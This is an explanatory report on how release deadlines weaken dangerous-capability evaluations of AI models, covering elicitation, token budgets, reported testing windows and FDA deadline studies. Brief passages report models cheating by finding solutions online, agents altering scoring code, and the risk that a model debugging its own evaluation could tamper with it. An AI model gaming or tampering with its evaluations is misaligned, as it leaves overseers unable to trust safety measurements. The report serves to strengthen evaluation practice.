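# Organizational safeguards against deadline-driven erosion of AI capability evaluations

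## How does a release date weaken a test for dangerous capabilities?

Companies that build large AI models test what the models can do before release. These tests are called capability evaluations, and the ones discussed here mainly check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

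A developer's safety framework is its published policy on testing for severe risks and acting on the results. The EU's voluntary 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act, requires every signatory to have one. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report that describes the tests and safeguards. External evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), do some of the testing.

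The model changes while all this is being prepared. During training the developer saves versions of it, known as checkpoints, and the final checkpoint is the version that customers get. Nobody can test the final checkpoint until it exists, and by then the company may have promised a launch date to customers, investors or the press. If training overruns by three weeks and the launch date stays fixed, testers lose three weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

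Much of the work at stake is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability and often takes more than a plain question. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. Evaluators also wrap the model in an agent scaffold, software that lets it act, look at the result and act again. AISI compares the gains from elicitation to those from five to twenty times as much training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks elicitation made much more difference than the choice of model version. It concludes that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

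### From design to decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that it will release a model on 30 June and expects training to finish on 1 May. The evaluators plan to spend about eight weeks testing whether the model can break into a simulated corporate network. Training finishes on 8 June, which leaves them three weeks. This is their evaluation window, the time they have to design, run and analyse their tests before someone decides whether to release the model.

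The team first designs the test by deciding who might misuse the model, which tasks stand in for the attack, and what score would count as dangerous. A well-organized team does much of this during training. But if the new model is far better than its predecessor, the existing tests can be too easy. A benchmark no longer distinguishes between models when most of them score near the top, and someone has to build a harder one. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that external evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build their own scaffolds or re-run failed tests. They fall back on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which catch the obvious problems. In the example, the team sets aside its new network and reuses last year's.

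Then the team adapts the test to the model. Guidelines from METR (2024), a research nonprofit, call for at least basic extra training of the model in following instructions and using tools, plus the best scaffold available. A team in a hurry runs the new model in the old scaffold, which can understate the model's capabilities. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%.

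Debugging takes up the largest part of METR's guidelines. The team practises on one set of tasks and keeps another for the final score. It sorts the failures on the practice tasks into spurious and real ones. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix removes it on nearly every task. Examples include software that cuts off half the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a wrong time limit that stops the run. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also allows for cases in which a fix for one task would hurt performance on another. The team repairs the spurious failures, tries to overcome the real ones by training the model or giving it tools, and repeats the process. It stops when no spurious failures are left and it has dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the top five.

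METR described this guidance as informed guesswork, not yet confirmed by experiment. In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could finish the work within a month. A team facing a deadline could easily stop the loop after one round and classify the remaining failures as "real", and no one could tell from the score that it had stopped early.

How long a test takes depends on how many times the model attempts each task and how much work it may do per attempt, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Evaluators can easily reduce both, and external testers may have to, since they often share one rate-limited connection and some now get days instead of weeks, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. Extra machines let a team run more attempts at once, but they don't shorten a single long attempt,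 because each step can start only after the previous one finishes.

Analysis means reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. METR asks evaluators to read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts, which found that one model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks without attempting them. In a pass rate alone, those refusals would look like a lack of ability. Kirgis and colleagues' collection includes a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. AISI has also warned that bugs can cause underestimates.

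The write-up and the decision come last. METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally wants another team to try to find one. The hurried team can sign that declaration in good faith because it had no time to look. Executives then meet days before the launch to compare the result with the levels in the safety framework.

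A developer can also keep its release date by testing an earlier checkpoint while training continues. Every stage of testing then gets its full time, but the results describe a different model from the one released. AISI received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer one was the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks to attack) from start to finish. Testing only the older checkpoint would have missed this. Long testing windows create the same problem. Charnock and colleagues concede that a model may change significantly over the 20 business days that the EU code considers appropriate for most tests.

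### Why haste favours the finding "not dangerous"

Most of the cuts a team makes to meet a release date lower the model's score or leave it unchanged, and evaluators read a low score as "not dangerous". This is because every shortcut in elicitation takes away a chance for the model to succeed. One clean success is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but to show that it can't, the team has to rule out that a better prompt, a missing tool or a longer run would have let it succeed.

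The best measurements come from experiments with token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. They compare ordinary testing, which allows a small budget and a single answer, to examining a human expert "under severe time pressure". On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added an average of 11.9. The extra budget added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests clinical reasoning, and 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks that already allow large budgets. How much a tight budget understates a model's ability therefore depends on the subject and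 on how tight the budget was.

A small token budget hides much of what a model can do in cyberattacks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A small budget rules out the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take a skilled person longer also take a model more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours and that no tested model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models on cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised that estimate from roughly 2 hours to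 14. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a budget that was large enough last year may be too small this year.

None of these experiments put evaluators on a deadline. They show how a smaller budget affects a score. A fixed release date probably leads to a smaller budget, but that is an inference. Price alone doesn't explain small budgets, since an attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. The expense comes from running many tasks many times, which also takes days.

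Haste can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Models sometimes cheat, and a team that doesn't read the transcripts will mistake the cheating for skill. NIST, the US standards agency, found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved hacking challenges by finding the solutions online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that altered the scoring code. Evaluators can also overestimate a model by dismissing too many of its failures as spurious. More time should reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, as Charnock and colleagues argue, so haste tends to push results toward "not dangerous" but doesn't always do so.

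But a mistaken finding of danger is more likely to be caught than a mistaken finding of no danger. People with a strong interest in the launch will check a result that delays it, while hardly anyone has a reason to reopen a result that lets it go ahead. This is a problem because even unhurried tests leave open whether a model is dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

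### What ten attempts can show

A little arithmetic shows how much a short test run can miss. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no particular model.

Suppose a model succeeds at an attack on 5% of independent attempts. It fails n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts will probably see no successes, even though an attacker who makes fifty will probably succeed at least once.

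When an evaluator has seen no successes in n attempts, the usual estimate of how high the true success rate could still be is the one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the rate p at which all n attempts would fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 5% | Upper bound on the rate if no attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
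| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 6% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

A model that succeeds one time in four could still fail ten times in a row. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 5% takes about sixty consecutive failures.

The bound also accounts only for bad luck, not for poor elicitation. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could move it across a risk threshold. A rushed team that gives this model ten attempts at the smaller budget has a 60% chance of seeing no success. It would then report, correctly for that budget, that the success rate is probably below 26%, even though the rate is 30% at the larger budget. Ten attempts at the larger budget would have produced at least one success 97% of the time.

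### One deadline, several tests

A developer can guard against a bad test by running several, since one may catch what another misses. This depends on the tests failing for unrelated reasons, but a deadline can weaken all of them at once. Three tests may all use the same half-finished scaffold and early checkpoint, and be run by the same exhausted staff.

Again with illustrative numbers, suppose a model really is dangerous and three tests look for the danger. With normal time each test misses it 5% of the time; in a rush, 40%. Suppose also that 30% of releases are rushed, and that within each kind of release the three tests miss independently. All three miss in 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of normal releases and in 0.4³, or 6.4%, of rushed ones. Over all such releases that makes

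0.7 × 0.0125% + 0.3 × 6.4% ≈ 1.9%.

If the three tests were independent and each had the average miss rate of 15.5%, all three would miss a dangerous capability about 0.4% of the time (0.155³). The actual rate is five times as high, and rushed releases account for more than 99% of it.

Adding a fourth test under the same conditions would lower the 1.9% to about 0.8%. Ending the rush would lower it to 0.0125%, one release in 8,000. On these numbers, a developer gains far more by protecting the process than by adding tests to it. Five safeguards aim to do that, each at a different point:

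- A minimum evaluation window is a shortest permitted time for testing before the release decision. It protects the slow middle of the work, from adaptation and debugging to analysis.
- A pre-registered evaluation plan is a dated plan, fixed before anyone sees results, that states which tests the team will run, how, and what the results will mean. It protects the design from quiet trimming and the results from convenient readings.
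- A release gate on the final checkpoint is a condition that the version customers will get must meet before it goes out. It protects the match between the model that evaluators tested and the model that the company ships.
- Separation of evaluators from product teams means that the people who run the tests do not answer to the people who own the launch date. It protects the analysis and the write-up.
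- A veto is a power to stop a release that the executives responsible for the product cannot overrule. It protects the decision itself.

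## What is the evidence that deadlines have made evaluations worse?

The complaint that a company rushed its safety tests can mean that the testers had less time, did less testing, or missed a danger. Testers with less time may still run every planned test if they get more staff or machines, and testers who skip tests will miss nothing if the model is harmless. The evidence that evaluators have lost time is good, because some of it comes from the companies themselves. The evidence that they did less testing comes mostly from anonymous insiders, who have not named a dangerous capability that a hurried test missed. The best numbers on how haste affects safety decisions come from the review of new drugs in the United States.

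### One week for GPT-4o

In October 2023, OpenAI announced a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or severely harm many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o, in the spring of 2024, was the team's first big chance to apply its new testing procedure. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that testers had squeezed the evaluations into a single week.

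Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

The most detailed account came from a member of the preparedness team who spoke on OpenAI's behalf, also anonymously. He said he saw in April that time would be short, and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before launch, the team held dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reads a scorecard of the risks and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would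 have limited time to analyse the results.

This is roughly what a competent team does when it can't move the date. Much of the preparation happened before the model was ready, so "one week" understates the total work. But debugging and reading transcripts are slow, and neither can start until the team has the model.

The fallback plan made bad news easier to report, because a tester who found something alarming would have changed which version went out without cancelling the launch. But someone had to find the problem within the week, so the plan did not protect against a capability that a hurried test failed to reveal.

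OpenAI and its critics agree that time was short. The preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

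The claim about lost time is solid, since a company has little reason to admit this if it isn't true. It is unclear whether any testing was lost, because the Post's story gives no figure for how long the tests should have taken and names no test that the team dropped. As for whether a danger was missed, the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought.

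The problems with GPT-4o's testing don't seem to have been isolated. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His remark is about the company's priorities in general, so it is weak evidence about any particular test.

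### From months to days

In April 2025, nine months after OpenAI promised more time for testing, eight people told the Financial Times that they had only days to evaluate new models. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or third-party testers who said they would normally have had several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless" and thought that OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

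The Financial Times went further than the Post, reporting less testing as well as less time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com article, summarizes the newspaper as reporting that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into them. The newspaper also reported a complaint that OpenAI ran some tests on earlier checkpoints. Many other outlets covered the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the same eight people, so their coverage adds no evidence.

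OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework.

The automation argument is plausible, because software can run thousands of tasks overnight and a model can grade answers that experts once graded by hand. If most of the old six months went on such work, OpenAI could have finished much sooner without cutting the tests. But automation helps much less with designing new tests or running tests that use people. Uplift trials, for example, measure how much better participants do at a dangerous task with the model's help, so they can't finish until the participants do.

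The comparison with GPT-4 is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before OpenAI announced its preparedness team, so the company can't have spent those six months on the same set of tests. GPT-4 was also a large step up from its predecessor, whereas some later releases were smaller updates that arguably needed less new work. To tell whether testing shrank along with the schedule, one would want to know how many tasks, attempts and tokens were used to test each model, and how many hours people spent reading the transcripts.

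Eight sources is a lot for a story like this, but each may have seen only part of the process. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalized that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had done it. A tester who had four days can describe that work reliably but may not know what other teams were running at the same time. The people who talk to reporters are also likely to be the unhappy ones. But some people with relevant knowledge have probably kept quiet. The Post's sources feared retaliation, and in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

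Together, the eight accounts are strong evidence that many testers had less time. They are moderate evidence that OpenAI tested less thoroughly, because people who did the work said so and the company disputed it only in general terms. They don't show that OpenAI released a model with a dangerous capability that it had overlooked.

### A model that helped to debug its own tests

Anthropic made the clearest written admission of time pressure in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". They used it through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and change programs.

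Anthropic said this could be a problem because a model with goals of its own could interfere with the software that measures its abilities. It added that as models improve and schedules stay compressed, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It judged that the risk had not been significant for Opus 4.6, because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous and coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model.

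*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. The objection is partly right. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with the tests, we would expect to find no evidence against it, so the second of Anthropic's reasons is weak on its own. The first reason doesn't depend on these tests, but it does depend on how well anyone understands what current training produces. An independent team could remove the circularity by rebuilding a sample of the tests without the model's help and checking whether the scores match.

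Even without a scheming model, an ordinary coding mistake that nobody has time to review can corrupt a score. This makes the automation defence less convincing, because a company that saves time by handing work to a model then needs time to check that work.

Anthropic's statement is good evidence of time pressure, since the company volunteered it. It also shows that the pressure changed how the team worked, which is more specific than anything in OpenAI's replies. It doesn't show that the team ran fewer tests, and with the model's help the team may well have run more than it otherwise could have.

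The same system card suggests that deadlines are not the only problem. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic wrote that its cyber benchmarks could no longer track further progress. The model had also roughly reached the score limits that Anthropic had set for ruling out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. The company therefore ruled out that level of skill mainly on the basis of staff impressions and an internal survey, in which none of 16 participants thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic repeated a warning from the system card of the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, that confident rule-outs were becoming harder. It attributed the difficulty to models reaching the top of the tests and to uncertainty about the thresholds themselves, and did not mention time pressure.

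An extra month could have added a lot if evaluators had spent it building harder tests or better scaffolds, but more time with the same saturated benchmarks would have added little. On one of Anthropic's automated evaluations, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that deadline pressure is growing. Its author had earlier criticized OpenAI for short evaluation periods, and now observes that even Anthropic releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days. He still expected that proper testing would have supported the release of Opus 4.6, and he doesn't allege that Anthropic let a dangerous model through. His complaint is about how much anyone could know when the decision was made.

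### What happened to drugs approved just before a deadline

Nobody has compared a large number of rushed and unhurried AI releases. Researchers were able to make this comparison for medicines because a change in US law created something close to an experiment.

Before 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, had no time limit for its reviews, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug makers in return for a promise to review nine out of ten new drugs on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, shortened to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19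 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, compared with 3% of the others.

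The FDA objected that the researchers had made mistakes in their data. That July Carpenter conceded that they had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many as well. In his revised figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

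Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the corrected figures, the odds are 15/85 for drugs approved near the deadline and 5/95 for the others, so the odds ratio is about 3.4. The uncorrected figures give about 5.3.

The correction shows that the finding depends on few cases. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs with severe problems in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other, and a handful of extra cases reduced the odds ratio by a third. A rough calculation from those counts puts the 95% confidence interval at about 1.5 to 8. An effect is likely, but the data don't show whether it is modest or very large.

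Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the work in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checking whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's behaviour. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a not-yet-approved drug in each month of its review. Under the six-month deadline, that rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the law there was no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month twelve while the deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after Congress shortened it, a shift that is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

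They then looked at the safety record of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, and counted an approval as near the deadline if it came in the two months before it. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The table shows their results beside the simpler figures from 2008.

| Study and outcome | Near the deadline | At other times | Odds ratio |
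|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, original: withdrawal or new black-box warning | 14% | 3% | about 5.3 (unadjusted) |
| 2008, corrected: withdrawal or new black-box warning | 15% | 5% | about 3.4 (unadjusted) |
| 2012: new black-box warning | | | 3.27 |
| 2012: withdrawal for safety reasons | | | 6.92 |
| 2012: maker stops selling one form of the drug | | | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

The later study is not an independent replication, since it has the same lead researcher and many of the same drugs. It does deal better with the most obvious alternative explanation, that drugs with worrying data take longer to review and so are more often approved near the deadline. If that fully explained the result, drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law existed should have done just as badly. Carpenter and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and report that it supported their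 main result.

Without a deadline, however, the FDA might have approved some of the difficult drugs in month 15 with the same labels and the same later problems. In that case, the deadline would have moved their approval to month ten without making them more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues also include the usual caveats about inferring causes from observational data.

Researchers at the FDA have continued to dispute the finding. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for features of a review that predict later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. Priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have these problems, but other easily measured information from the review generally didn't predict them. They concluded that reviewers may be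 unable to foresee these problems from the data they have at the time. If so, two more months of review would not have helped.

The strongest newer evidence is about informal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. December accounts for about 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in the paper's international sample, when an even spread would give 8%. US approvals also jump in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while approvals in China, Japan and South Korea jump in the week before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving.

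Drugs approved in these rushes had significantly more reported adverse effects, including deaths, and the difference was larger in the busiest Decembers. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that December drugs were more novel or harder to review, or that companies timed their applications so that tired regulators would review them. Reports of adverse effects are a noisy measure because widely used drugs have more of them, though the researchers tried to adjust for this in the US data. They roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they don't claim that the rush does harm on balance.

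### From drugs to AI models

Rushed drug regulators tend to err toward approval rather than rejection, and rushed AI evaluators probably do too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators err this way because everyone can see how many drugs an agency has approved, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which the penalty for missing a deadline is certain and quick, while the penalty for a poor decision is uncertain and slow. An AI company with a launch date is in a similar position, with the added pressure of earning money from the release.

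The December result suggests that a deadline can distort judgement even when it isn't legally binding, as regulators hurried to finish pending work before a holiday though no rule required it. This matters for AI evaluations because a launch date is usually a target that a company sets for itself.

Carpenter and colleagues also looked at FDA advisory committees, and their evidence suggests that the harm arises at the end of the process, when officials deliberate over the results and decide what warnings to give. The GPT-4o case is similar, because the advisers who had to interpret the results knew beforehand that they would have little time.

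There is no good reason to expect the odds ratio of 3.4 to hold for AI. By the time the FDA's review begins, a company has usually spent five to ten years on human trials, and the reviewers' main task is to examine the results. AI evaluators have to run their experiments and review the results in the same window, so hurrying means they run fewer experiments, whereas a hurried FDA reviewer still has the completed trials. The argument by Schick and colleagues that the warning signs weren't in the data also has less force for AI, because evaluators with more time can produce new data. This suggests that haste could do more damage in AI than in medicine. However, a developer can restrict or withdraw a model within hours if it hosts the model itself, while a drug is already in people's homes.

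The FDA is also separate from the companies it regulates. An AI developer that tests its own model owns the product, sets the deadline and judges the result. It can move the date more easily than the FDA could, but it has stronger reasons not to.

The drug research would be hard to repeat for AI. Withdrawals and black-box warnings are public, and researchers could compare hundreds of drugs. They also had years for problems to emerge. In a study of new drugs summarized on a BMJ blog, the first new safety problem typically came to light 4.2 years after approval. AI companies often replace a model within months, and someone who uses a model to plan an attack will not report it.

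Even with perfect records, there would be too few releases to detect a difference for a long time. Suppose that severe problems followed 15% of rushed AI releases and 5% of unhurried ones, as in the corrected drug figures. There would still be a 20% chance that no severe problem followed any of ten rushed releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need about 140 releases of each kind. A company that released a new model every month would need more than twenty years to produce that many.

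## How long does an evaluation need, and do developers allow that long?

The most direct remedy for a short evaluation window is a rule requiring a longer one. An often proposed minimum is 20 business days, or four weeks, a figure that gets much of its authority from the EU's Code of Practice.

### Twenty business days

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires developers, among other things, to give the people who run their evaluations enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results competently. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

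Because the Code gives 20 days only as an example, a developer can give evaluators less time without plainly breaking it. A developer that allows ten days can argue that this was enough because its tests are automated and the team built them during training. The AI Office, the EU body that receives developers' reports, would have to show that nobody could have done the work competently in that time, which is much harder than showing that evaluators had fewer than 20 days. The looser wording on testing time looks deliberate, because the Code sets firm limits elsewhere. For instance, developers must confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of confirming it.

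The four-week example still gives the AI Office a normal case for comparison, and developers must describe, in a report on each model, the access and other resources that in-house and outside evaluators received. How much this matters depends on enforcement. The flexibility can also help evaluators, since a team that has to invent a new method can argue that four weeks is too short.

Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate time on the same terms, but a developer doesn't have to bring them in if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know it well and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. For a given risk, a new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

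- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- There is no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

This exemption is sensible for a cheaper version of an existing model, which hardly needs another month of outside testing. Its weakness is that whether the slow tests are run depends on the results of quick ones. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large token budgets suggests that two models could score the same on a lightweight benchmark but differ greatly when each gets 50 million tokens. The Code tells developers to leave a safety margin for measurement error but lets them choose its size. The exemption doesn't cover a model that clearly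 outperforms its predecessor, so it mainly affects small updates, which in-house teams still have to test.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to assess substantially novel systems, as quoted by miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The Code treats the same period, four weeks, as a normal window for most tests. Neither wording requires a developer to wait 20 days.

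Charnock and colleagues are stricter. They propose three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the model, including versions without safety training | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Significant jumps in capability | At least 20 business days |
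| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Major jumps, or releases that depend on the results | More than 20 business days |

Under this scheme, even a minor update gets four weeks of outside testing, whereas the Code would let a developer skip outside evaluators for many minor updates. They differ partly because Charnock and colleagues read the Code's example as a requirement, though its wording doesn't go that far.

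They also suggest that better access can partly make up for lost time. If evaluators can see the probabilities behind a model's answers, their results are less noisy and they need fewer attempts. But evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access, so a developer that offers it in exchange for a shorter evaluation may gain little.

The Code doesn't explain why the figure is 20 days. It roughly matches METR's hope that a small, experienced team could finish its guidelines within a month, which was also a guess. To help check the figure, several teams could independently test the same model and record their best scores after 5, 10, 20 and 40 days. The Code's example would be generous if scores stopped rising after two weeks, and too short if they were still rising at day 40.

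### What outside evaluators have received

The table shows how long outside evaluators had with some well-known models before release. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks. The last column converts the periods into weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Period on record | Weekdays |
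|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | about 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | about 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release | 15 of work, up to 20 of access |
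| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November, from first access to draft report | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
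| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No dates given | unknown |

Most of these figures are second-hand, taken from system cards and METR reports as quoted in a compilation by miclchen. An AI model drafted the compilation and a person spot-checked it. METR's own report confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Charnock and colleagues also cite the short window for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists the model versions it received but not when it received them.

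METR may have had 20 business days with GPT-5, but only if it kept its access until the day of release, which is unclear from the public record. The other known access windows ranged from 3 to about 15 weekdays. Charnock and colleagues similarly found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

The table can't show whether testing windows are shrinking across the industry. It mixes evaluators with different jobs, and it lacks the windows for many models whose outside tests were of undisclosed length, which could be longer or shorter than the ones listed. It also leaves out in-house teams, which can start work on early checkpoints long before an outside evaluator sees the model.

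Even when the access window is known exactly, it can be longer than the time available for testing. Outside testers had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, but OpenAI's preparedness team had to compress its evaluations into a single week.

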